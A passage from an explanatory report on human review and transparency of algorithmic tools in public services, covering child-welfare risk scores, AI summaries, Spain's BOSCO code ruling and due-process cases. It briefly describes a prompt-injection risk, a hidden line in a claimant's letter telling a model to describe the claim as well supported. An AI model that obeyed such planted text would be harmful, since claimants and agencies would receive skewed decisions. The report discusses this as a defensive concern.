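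The investigators who visit families are not supposed to see the score, so that they form their own view. But in a current lawsuit, parents with disabilities allege that a caseworker explained the removal of their child by telling them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss the case, though that ruling does not establish what happened. If the allegation is true, staff used the label for far more than the decision it was designed to inform.

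### What screeners did with wrong scores

The main fear about human review is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official may act on a false alarm or ignore a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers can rarely study this bias in real cases because no ethics board would let them show child-welfare staff false scores.

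After Allegheny County launched its risk-scoring model, a technical fault fed it zeros in place of some real data, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 reports to compare the scores screeners saw with recalculated, correct ones.

Screeners sent an investigator in 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, as the county then called its high-risk default, and in 57% of those where the label appeared only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second, so the screeners had evidently noticed a real difference between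 them.

These results are encouraging, but "wrong" here means only that a score differed from the one the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still misstate a child's risk. Most of the errors were also small, and screeners showed little resistance to scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still hear the allegation and open the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether later recruits can do as well. By now a screener could have ten years' experience and never have worked without a score.

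### Why the studies of race seem to disagree

The ACLU published its audit in 2023 with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights. Using data and model weights from the county, they found that the tool would label 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the inputs, but Rittenhouse and colleagues state that the model does not use it. Two of them built the model, so they are probably right. The disparity can arise even if race is not an input, because records of jail or earlier investigations differ by race.

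*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates that if the county had followed the tool without any human judgment, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children in discretionary reports, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool actually investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

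This was Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' second analysis, done after the county sent them a corrected dataset. Their original paper had put the gaps at 20 and 9 points. The finding about race held, but the finding about accuracy reversed. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. The researchers now decline to say which is more accurate. An agency that claims its tool beats its staff by a few points should have to show that the result doesn't depend on how it cleaned the data.

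Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, compared decisions on 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. That gap then fell by 3.3 points, or about a third. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or roughly half, but this result is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

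Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county hired them to build the tool and that they still work with the county on other projects. These ties are a good reason to want an independent team to repeat the analysis, but not to ignore the result. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data.

| Study | What it compares | Finding on race |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU and HRDAG | Black households with other households, as the tool labels them | The tool labels more Black households high-risk |
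| Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues | Screeners using the tool with the tool alone | Screeners produce a smaller gap |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners using the tool with screeners before it | The tool and screeners together produce a smaller gap |

All three findings can be true at once. Screeners were already investigating Black families more often before 2016. Always following the tool would have produced a large racial gap in investigations, but screeners who used it as one source among several ended up with a somewhat smaller gap than before. Critics tend to compare the tool with equal treatment, while defenders compare it with the old process. An overseer needs to compare it with the old process to decide whether to keep it, and with equal treatment to decide whether the county treats families fairly.

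The size of the improvement is less certain. In the corrected data that Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues used, the gap fell by only 0.7 points, from 7.8 before the tool. They counted children rather than reports and covered a shorter period, which may explain the difference. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) also found that racial gaps in the early decisions generally narrowed under a later version of the tool, but could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of the pandemic or other changes the county made at the same time.

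Much of the improvement seems to come from the default to investigate. Among the highest-scoring reports, the racial gap in investigations fell by 6 points. The pattern suggests that the gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families, so a smaller gap did not always mean less intrusion. Screeners missed fewer children who later went into foster care, but more investigations of the highest-scoring reports also ended without a removal. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others may only have been frightened by the visit.

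### The Colorado trial

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Random assignment rules out most other explanations for a change. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20, again predicting removal within two years; for the rest, the screen showed no score. Workers did not have to look at the score, and no score triggered an investigation by default. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

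Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which child-welfare staff do not write. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries (about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17). If the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and drug exposure, just meets that standard.

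The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings suggest that once the score had summed up the family's history, teams focused more on the new allegation and on what had recently changed at home. The workers knew about the new allegation, which was not in the model's data, and the tool saved them some digging through old records.

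Grimon and Mills also estimated that following the score alone would have done worse than letting people use it, although this estimate comes from a simulation. The trial found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, and it included only 170 Black children, too few to settle much about race. The trial is part of a research programme led by the two developers who built Allegheny's tool.

Allegheny's default appears to have narrowed a racial gap, and Colorado's optional score appears to have prevented injuries. Nobody has tested the two designs against each other on the same outcome, so agencies have no direct evidence for choosing between them.

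### Judges and laboratory experiments

Evidence from the courts is less encouraging. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who score high because they reoffend more often. Many judges consider young people less to blame. Overriding a score for that reason is a moral choice about punishment and should not be counted as a prediction error.

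Other overrides are harder to defend. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap widened after judges began using a risk tool. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Discretion to override the tool therefore seems to have reduced disparities in Allegheny County but increased them in Kentucky.

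In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used three Dutch experiments to test whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None found automation bias, since participants followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. The second found selective adherence, but the third, with civil servants, did not.

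The third experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The cases were also invented, and officials may behave differently when they have many real cases to finish by a deadline.

### Ben Green's objection

Human oversight can also do harm by making a bad tool seem acceptable. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still reassure legislators, who approve tools they would have refused without the promise of a human check. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who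 approved the decision, even though other people chose the tool.

Green wants agencies to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The studies from Allegheny and Colorado are the best evidence against his claim about ability, because in both places trained staff contributed something beyond the score. But those staff had their own sources of information, and in Colorado they also met to discuss each family, so we can infer little from the results about a lone official with a queue of cases and a recommendation on the screen.

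Another reply is that removing the human would leave only the flawed tool, which is usually worse. This is a good argument for keeping a reviewer, but it doesn't justify approving a tool because a reviewer exists, which is what Green objected to. He seems right about the burden of proof. The fair way to apply it is to test the tool and its reviewers together, since Colorado's score would probably have failed a test on its own even though it helped the people who used it.

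### How much review can fix

An agency needs evidence that review works, because reviewers can introduce almost as many errors as they fix. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions with a tool, and 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers check every decision and fix 40% of the wrong ones, but they also overturn 2% of the right ones. They fix 2,000 errors and introduce 1,900, so 4,900 decisions are still wrong after review.

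| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers fix | +2,000 | −2,000 |
| Right decisions that reviewers overturn | −1,900 | +1,900 |
| After review | 95,100 | 4,900 |

The 3,900 overrides leave the agency with 100 fewer mistakes. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 16,700 hours, or 167 hours for each mistake avoided. The agency could truthfully report that its staff override the tool thousands of times a year, which would sound like careful oversight.

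If *w* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct and *h* the share of right decisions that they spoil, then

share wrong after review = *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*h*

Review does more harm than good when *h* exceeds *cw* / (1 − *w*), which is about 2.1% here. The threshold is low because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones, and false positives have a similar cause. Review helps much more when the tool is worse. If 20,000 of the decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would reduce that to 13,600.

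The agency could also have reviewers focus on the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose it can pick out 10,000 doubtful decisions, perhaps those with missing documents, and these contain 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes. The same reviewers would correct 1,200 mistakes and make 140 correct decisions wrong, leaving 3,940 wrong decisions with a tenth of the work. They would never see the other 2,000 mistakes, so the agency should also give them a random sample of ordinary cases.

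### When the output is text

The screeners in Allegheny had the call and the family's records as well as a score. If the score was low but the records were alarming, they could see the conflict. A caseworker who reads an AI-written summary in place of the records can't make that comparison. If the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the caseworker sees no reason to override it. The agency's log will show that the caseworker agreed with the model, and the decision will look justified.

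The Home Office's pilot of AI summaries in asylum cases shows how important it is for someone to read the original transcript. Without the specialists who removed the bad summaries, decision-makers handling 1,000 claims would have received about 90 faulty summaries, with nothing to identify them. They would also have had less time to find the errors, since the reported savings imply that the time spent reviewing a transcript fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

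People who attended a meeting can most easily catch errors in its notes. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers who use AI to transcribe and write up their meetings. One described a tool that had recorded suicidal thoughts the client never mentioned. The social worker could correct the note, but a manager who read it a month later would have had no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a prosecutor could not have known that the witness in Hertfordshire never described the woman's hair.

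Even a careful reader can't detect some biases in a model's summary. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics swapped the gender in copies of real care notes on 617 people and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "complex" and "disabled" more often for men, although the notes were otherwise the same. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. These models are now old, but a caseworker would still have the same difficulty, because each summary looks reasonable by itself and the caseworker never sees the other version.

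In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. They gave a language model 6,031 case notes from 100 families and asked whether each note showed work on the goals in the family's service plan. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted agency staff about the difficult ones.

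| Length of case | Model and researcher agreed | Notes without relevant work that the model marked as showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 80% | 27% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78% | 32% |
| 233 to 387 days | 73% | 47% |
| 388 days or more | 73% | 38% |

The model did worse on longer cases, where a busy caseworker would most want help. It tended to report progress that hadn't happened. If a plan mentioned safety, for example, it counted almost any note about safety as progress. It also missed details that a social worker would readily understand, such as a hospital's initials and a "Form 1", which in one case were signs of mental health treatment. In the longest cases, new problems often made the plan out of date. A parent under house arrest can't make progress on visiting a child, and a tracker that follows only the old goals will miss the new problems that now matter more.

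The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 that could run on local computers to protect the families' privacy. A frontier model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But some of the disagreement had nothing to do with the model. In one case, the plan called for a mediator between separated parents, and the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating. Even the agency's staff could not easily say whether that counted as progress.

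Moon and colleagues also instructed the model to summarise each note first and then judge progress from the summary. They did this to even out differences in format, and they do not blame it for the errors. But anything the summary left out was unavailable when the model judged progress. If an agency has one model summarise a file and another make a recommendation from the summary, its reviewer is even further removed from the file.

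### Designing review that works

If reading a disability file properly takes 45 minutes, a caseworker can read nine in a seven-hour day. If a manager sets a target of 20, staff won't have time to read them all properly, even if the policy promises that they will. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research showing that time pressure and complicated tasks also make automation bias worse. An agency should measure how long a proper check takes before it sets targets, and subtract that time from the savings it expects. For example, if an AI summary saves 23 minutes but takes 10 to check, the net saving is 13 minutes.

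When an AI model summarizes a case file, every statement in the summary should link to the page it came from. These links help caseworkers catch invented facts, but they don't reveal omitted ones. So before opening the summary, the caseworker should skim the file and note the evidence that seems most important, at least in any case that might end in a refusal. Staff should also decide a random tenth of their cases without AI. This maintains the skills that Allegheny's first screeners already had when they began using its tool, and gives the agency a current baseline for comparison with AI-assisted decisions.

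In Allegheny, closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's approval, while accepting the default requires nothing extra. If disagreeing always takes more work than agreeing, tired people will agree. A fairer rule would require staff to write one sentence whether they agree or disagree, naming the document or fact that decided the case. The agency could then compare overrides across offices and groups to find problems like Kentucky's. Some staff will paste in the same sentence every time, so someone has to read a sample.

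The only direct way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch is to plant known ones. An office could take 60 closed files a year, leave a decisive letter out of each summary, and mix the files in with the normal work. If staff catch 24, the catch rate is 40%, though with so few files the true rate could be from about 28% to 52%. Managers should tell staff in advance that they do this and make sure that no planted file can lead to a real letter or payment. To estimate how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, the office needs a second person to re-examine a sample of real overrides without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

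Because caseworkers fear blame for going against a score, a written rule should protect anyone who overrides the system in good faith and records a reason. Managers should not measure performance by how often caseworkers agree with the system. The rule must not automatically protect caseworkers who agree with the system, either. A caseworker who approves an obviously false summary is still responsible for it, provided the agency allowed enough time to check.

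Staff also need to know how their decisions turned out. Allegheny's screeners normally did not learn what happened to the families they referred or turned away, so they had little chance to improve. The county could send each screener a short monthly list of outcomes. The list would be incomplete for families nobody investigated, because unreported harm does not appear in the records.

These rules cost money, and a small office may not be able to follow all of them. It should at least protect reviewers' reading time and plant a few errors to test them. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors, the agency should stop describing human review as a safeguard.

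### What carries over

Reviewers of a risk score or a chatbot's draft need enough time, their own source of information and permission to disagree. In both cases, an agency should measure how many mistakes its reviewers fix and how many they add, because the number of overrides doesn't distinguish between the two.

An agency that uses a general-purpose model has to have reviewers look at the case file before they read the model's summary, so that the summary doesn't shape their view of the file. When the agency tests reviewers by planting errors in summaries, it has to leave out evidence as well as insert false statements, and it has to repeat the test when the model or its instructions change.

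Allegheny County could require a supervisor's approval to close any report with a score of 18 or more. An AI-written summary has no score to trigger such a rule, so the agency has to select high-stakes cases, such as every refusal, and a random sample for a second review.

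## Publishing how the system works

Caseworkers see one file at a time, so they can miss an error that repeats across thousands of cases. Outsiders sometimes spot the pattern if the agency gives them a public description of the system, test results or source code, the instructions that programmers write. Each of these helps different people. In Spain, a group seeking source code won in court after seven years, but had still not received it by the end of that year.

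### Spain's electricity discount

Spanish households at risk of energy poverty can get a discount on their electricity bills. They apply to their electricity company, but a government computer program called BOSCO decides who qualifies. *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, describes how it works. The company enters the household's details, BOSCO checks them against the legal criteria, and the company sees a green or red flag, which it must follow. This keeps applicants' tax and family records from the company. But a red flag comes with a reason only if BOSCO could not complete the check.

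The ministry launched BOSCO in November 2017, and everyone who already had the discount had to register again by the end of 2018. Rejected applicants began to contact Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, published by the open-software campaign group FSFE, describes a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. As a widowed pensioner she qualified regardless of income, but BOSCO rejected her. Civio also told the court that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention.

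Nobody has shown how many people lost the discount because of these errors. FSFE reports that about 1.5 million recipients got through the new process, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million eligible people. Civio blamed the software, the complicated application process and the unexplained rejections. The government had also tightened the rules.

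### Seven years of refusals

Civio asked for the source code in 2018 so that it could compare the program with the law.

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ministry | Did not answer |
| February 2019 | Transparency council | Granted the technical specification and test results, but not the code |
| December 2021 | Court of first instance | Refused the code, citing intellectual property and security |
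| April 2024 | National Court | Refused again |
| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Ordered the state to give Civio the code |

The official whose unit ran BOSCO had warned that an attacker could study the code, find an unknown flaw and read applicants' records, including whether someone was disabled or a victim of gender violence. The official said the attacker might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more severe.

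The Supreme Court accepted that disclosure carries some risk. But if a risk common to all programs justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain any code. The lower courts had failed to weigh the danger in this case against the public interest. The code contains no applicants' data, and outside reviewers can find flaws that the ministry has missed. Spain had itself published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

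The judges agreed with the government that copyright covers BOSCO. They rejected Civio's argument that the program was in effect a regulation, which Spanish copyright law would not protect. But copyright exists largely to reward creators and help them recover their costs, and the state had written this program to carry out a public duty. The ministry could limit any harm by forbidding Civio to republish the code or requiring confidentiality.

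The Tribunal Supremo held that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. It relied on the facts that BOSCO made decisions automatically, gave no reasons for them and belonged to the state. A company that owned the software would have a stronger claim to secrecy. The judgment is therefore narrower than Civio's claim that it now applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. FSFE also points out that the precedent binds only Spain, and that a Dutch court refused to release the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates.

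### After the judgment

Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025 and made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. No account of the code's contents appears to have come out by early December 2026. In August, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a €25,000 grant for Civio to file new requests based on the ruling, record how agencies resist them, and choose two or three cases for court. Agencies seem likely to resist, since Civio has counted 1,266 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which Spanish authorities did not comply with a transparency ruling.

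*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (Boix Palop, 2026) relies on the newsroom Civio's account that BOSCO was still rejecting eligible people years after Civio had reported the problem. The ministry could have corrected the program without disclosing its code. An overseer should therefore set a deadline for fixing a known error without waiting for a dispute about disclosure to end.

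Boix Palop also discusses an opponent of disclosure, the legal scholar Alejandro Huergo, who compares BOSCO to a calculator. Huergo argues that people don't need the code to correct a mistake, just as they don't need to look inside an official's mind, because a court can check the decision against the law. He is partly right, since Civio found both errors without the code. But Civio depended on rejected applicants who suspected a mistake and knew whom to call. Testing the system with invented households is slow, because ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations and twenty produce more than a million. A programmer who reads the code can check the rule behind all of them.

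Most claimants can't read code, however. A public calculator that lets them enter an invented household and gives a reason for its answer would help them more. Civio analysed 250 court decisions and built a similar simulator, open to anyone, for a risk table that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 when deciding on temporary release.

### What registers contain

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the automated systems they use. For example, the entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes the kinds of data the model used and what staff did after a flag, but it doesn't give the weight of each fact or the threshold for a flag.

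The entry is also misleading, because someone who read only that page would think Amsterdam had abandoned a fairer and more accurate tool for no reason. The city still claims there, in text written before the live pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out doubtful applications better than staff do. Officials last edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after the city dropped the model, and marked it "out of use", but they did not give the pilot's results or the reason for stopping.

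Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe their tools. A full entry can be very useful. The technology department's record of GOV.UK Chat, for example, names the exact model version and describes each check.

Neither register can show how many systems are missing from it. California's first inventory was empty although agencies already had high-risk systems, and an official register is unlikely to include chatbots that civil servants start using on their own. An overseer can estimate the gap with a sample. For example, if an auditor checks 200 software purchases from an agency's accounts and finds 20 tools that should be registered, but only 8 of them are, the register covers roughly 40% of the purchased tools that belong in it and a smaller share of those the agency didn't buy.

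Registers have so far contributed little to the best-known investigations. The findings about bias in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Allegheny County came from data and model files that governments gave to journalists and researchers, in Rotterdam's case partly by accident. People could still use registers to find out what to request. Civio, which has more experience with such requests than most, is campaigning for a mandatory national register in Spain.

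### Test results and basic records

Britain's welfare department found disparities between groups in its Advances model by comparing the model's flags with what reviewers later discovered. The code would not have revealed them. The findings gave lawyers and campaigners better evidence than a description of the software could have, but the department kept the model. For publication to remove a disparity, somebody must have the power to demand a change.

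In the United States, campaigners are still trying to get basic records about a programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the agency that runs Medicare under the Freedom of Information Act on 25 March 2026. EFF (2026) warned that the programme could delay or deny necessary treatment and affect millions of people. A patient who needs an operation can't wait seven years to learn how the review works, so a government should publish the basic facts before such a programme starts.

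### Could claimants game a published model?

Fraud investigators have a serious reason to keep a model's criteria secret. If a model flags people who declare a rent just below the legal limit, a fraudster who knows this will declare a little less. Organised groups can share what they learn and adjust hundreds of applications at once. Honest people have no reason to change their answers, so the model keeps wrongly flagging them.

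The hypothetical tool described earlier flagged 240 wrong applications and 970 sound ones. If half of the applicants behind the 240 wrong ones learned to avoid being flagged, only 120 of the remaining 1,090 flags would be right, or 11% instead of 20%. The office would bother the same number of honest people but find half as many errors.

This argument does not apply to a program like BOSCO. Anyone who learns the rules for a discount and meets them is entitled to it, and lying about meeting them is fraud whether or not the code is public. Even for a fraud model, the danger depends on which variables are published, because a claimant can alter a declared rent but can't easily change an earlier claim in the office's own records. Publishing how often the model wrongly flags women or disabled people would barely help a fraudster.

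Courts have been unwilling to accept the argument that disclosure would help fraudsters unless the agency gives details. The Dutch state lost the SyRI case largely because it disclosed too little for judges to check the system. In the BOSCO case, Spain's National Court relied on a legal exemption for inspection and control, but the Supreme Court rejected this because the lower court had given no reasoning. An agency that explained how disclosing one particular variable would help fraudsters would have a better chance of keeping that variable secret.

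There is little direct evidence of how much gaming follows publication. France's family benefits agency, which has published its current model's code, could provide some by randomly checking people the model didn't flag to see whether their error rate changed. In the hypothetical office, gaming on that scale would raise the share of unflagged applications that are wrong from 0.7% to 2%. About 1,200 random checks before publication and 1,200 after would probably detect that increase.

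Until such evidence exists, an agency could publish the types of data its model uses and the error rates, show the full model to an auditor and a court, and withhold from the public only the details a claimant could exploit. It should release those too once it retires the model. The French agency's 2018 model is no longer in use, so fear of gaming is a poor reason to keep its code from the groups challenging it.

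### Why code explains little about a general-purpose model

BOSCO's code is a translation of legal rules, so a reader can compare each condition with the regulation. An agency that uses Claude or GPT also has code, but most of it only collects documents, sends them to the supplier and displays the reply. The reply depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the supplier adjusted during training. None of these numbers corresponds to a rule on how to treat a widow's pension, so a lawyer could not check the weights against a statute even if the supplier released them.

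Boix Palop argues that public bodies should disclose more when they use machine learning, including training data and technical parameters, because code alone explains little. An agency could disclose these for a risk score it built itself, but not for a frontier model.

Boix Palop also argues that software which settles decisions in advance functions as a regulation and needs similar publicity. The Supreme Court did not go that far, and he acknowledges that most Spanish scholars have rejected the view. But the argument applies well to general-purpose models, because their standing instructions, the text that an office sends with every request, are ordinary sentences about how to handle people's cases. An instruction that changes outcomes, like the six-month limit on specialists' reports in the refusal-letter example, works like a rule whether or not lawyers call it one, and claimants can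 understand it without a programmer.

### What to publish instead

Six kinds of information would together do for a general-purpose model much of what code does for BOSCO.

| Information | What an outsider can check | Do information laws reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the supplier or agency has changed the model | Usually, because contracts or settings record it |
| Standing instructions | Whether staff have added a rule that isn't in the law | Usually, if agency staff wrote them. A reseller may claim that its own are a trade secret |
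| Documents supplied to the model | Whether it works from complete and current rules | Usually for guidance, rarely for personal files |
| Test results | How often it fails, and for whom | Only if the agency ran tests or received the supplier's |
| Error and override rates | Whether it still fails in daily use, and whether staff correct it | Only if somebody recorded them |
| Stored inputs and outputs | What the model actually wrote | Partly. Privacy law limits access, and the supplier may hold the only copy |

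The last column follows from how these laws work. Spain's law covers content in any format that a public body holds and made or acquired in its work, and nobody in the BOSCO case disputed that this includes software. American and British laws likewise cover recorded information that an agency has, and don't require it to do new analysis. An agency that never measured its system's error rate can truthfully answer that it has no such record. Legislators therefore need to require agencies to measure error rates as well as publish them.

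European data protection law also provides a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, but only the person concerned has this right, and it applies mainly to fully automated decisions. It will often not cover a chatbot that gives advice or a model that summarises a file for an official.

Publication carries risks with these models. Someone who knows the standing instructions could write a letter with a hidden line telling the model to describe the claim as well supported. The agency can keep the wording of its security filters private and still publish every instruction about evidence or eligibility. It should also hold back some test questions, because a developer could train a later model on published ones.

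### One benefits chatbot

Suppose an office launches a chatbot to answer questions about an electricity discount like Spain's. A retired widow asks whether she qualifies, and the chatbot tells her that her income is too high. She doesn't apply, so the office never records a refusal and she has nothing to appeal.

With the six kinds of information, a journalist or advice worker could trace the mistake. They might find that the standing instructions tell the model to give the income limit first and keep answers short, or that the page on pensioners is missing from the list of documents the chatbot searches. If both look fine, they can ask the same model version the widow's question 20 times, with the same instructions and documents, and count how often the answer leaves out the exception.

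A single error rate could hide a much higher rate among a small group of claimants. Suppose the chatbot has 40,000 conversations a month, 200 of them with widowed pensioners. If it misinforms 40% of the pensioners and 2% of everyone else, it gives 876 wrong answers, an overall rate of 2.2%. The office should therefore publish error rates by topic and by type of claimant. A chatbot has no caseworker to override it, so the nearest substitute for an override rate is how often staff later have to correct what it told someone.

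The stored conversations are most useful after someone finds the error. If the office keeps them for twelve months, as the GOV.UK team does, it can look for the roughly 960 widowed pensioners who got a wrong answer and contact those who left their details. The conversations may mention illness or debt, so the public should see only a small sample with identifying information removed, but an auditor needs access to all of them.

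Claimants need something much shorter than the technical file, such as a page that explains what the chatbot can get wrong and how to reach a person. That page can link to the technical file, which includes every dated version of the chatbot's instructions, for anyone who wants to test the system.

### What carries over

An agency should publish the purpose, data and error rates of any system, whether a risk score or a chatbot, before using it on people. It should update this information with bad results as well as good ones, and if it stops using the system, it should explain why. If it wants to keep a detail secret, it should identify that detail and the harm that disclosure would cause.

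A register entry for a general-purpose model needs to list each high-stakes use, along with the model version and standing instructions in force on each date. Where information laws cover only existing documents, agencies also need a duty to test the model and store its output, or the public will have little to request.

A court could order the state to hand over BOSCO's code, which shows exactly how the program applies the law. Under the same order, an agency that uses Claude or Gemini would hand over some connecting software that doesn't explain the model's answers. Outsiders have to judge such a system by the instructions the agency gave it and the answers it produced.

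## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and compensating people

Someone whose benefit has just stopped needs to know why the office refused their particular claim, and to reach someone who can change the decision. A published error rate is little help to them. American lawyers call these protections due process. The US Constitution forbids governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without it, and courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property.

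Due process has four basic parts. The agency must tell the person what it plans to do and give reasons detailed enough for them to spot a mistake. The person must have a chance to answer, and the official who decides must be neutral.

How much procedure an agency owes someone depends on the case. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. Other things being equal, an agency therefore owes people a better appeal process when its tool is unreliable.

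### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho gives each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home. An assessor records the person's needs, and a program converts them into a dollar amount. For one woman, the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for the other entries. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to the complaint published by ACLU of Idaho (2019), and the state did not explain why in its notices.

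According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), officials started with 3,512 records to build the tool but could use only 733, because so many were wrong or incomplete. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The department estimated that up to 15% of participants would get too little. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they looked at, though these were presumably the budgets people had complained about.

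Appeals could not make up for such a poor tool. A manager would raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined that phrase, and people who lost their appeals were not told why. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian. Participants also could not use the booklet containing their assessment scores at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright.

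Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool and the appeals both violated due process. He gave the department 90 days to produce four plans: to let people use the relevant pages of the booklet, to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut, to define "health and safety", and to improve and regularly test the tool. An earlier order had already restored people's old budgets while the case continued, which probably helped them more than anything else the court did.

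The department had planned to test the tool regularly but, on legal advice, stopped during the lawsuit, which began in 2012. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the claimants' own lawyers, says the state still had no fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help a severely disabled person needed at home. In January 2016 the state switched to a formula that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Seven people sued a year later, alleging that the formula had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the state Supreme Court's ruling. A digest by the legal research service midpage lists people going without food and lying in soiled clothes among the results.

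The legal claim was procedural. State law requires an agency to give proper notice of a new rule before adopting it, and the department's notice had not mentioned the formula. In November 2017 the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly.

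The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department got an emergency rule through a legislative committee that same week. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding. The chief justice, dissenting, wrote that the department seemed to have got round the ban "by running to the legislature". When claimants win because a notice was defective, the agency may simply issue a better one.

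### Secret formulas in Houston and Wisconsin

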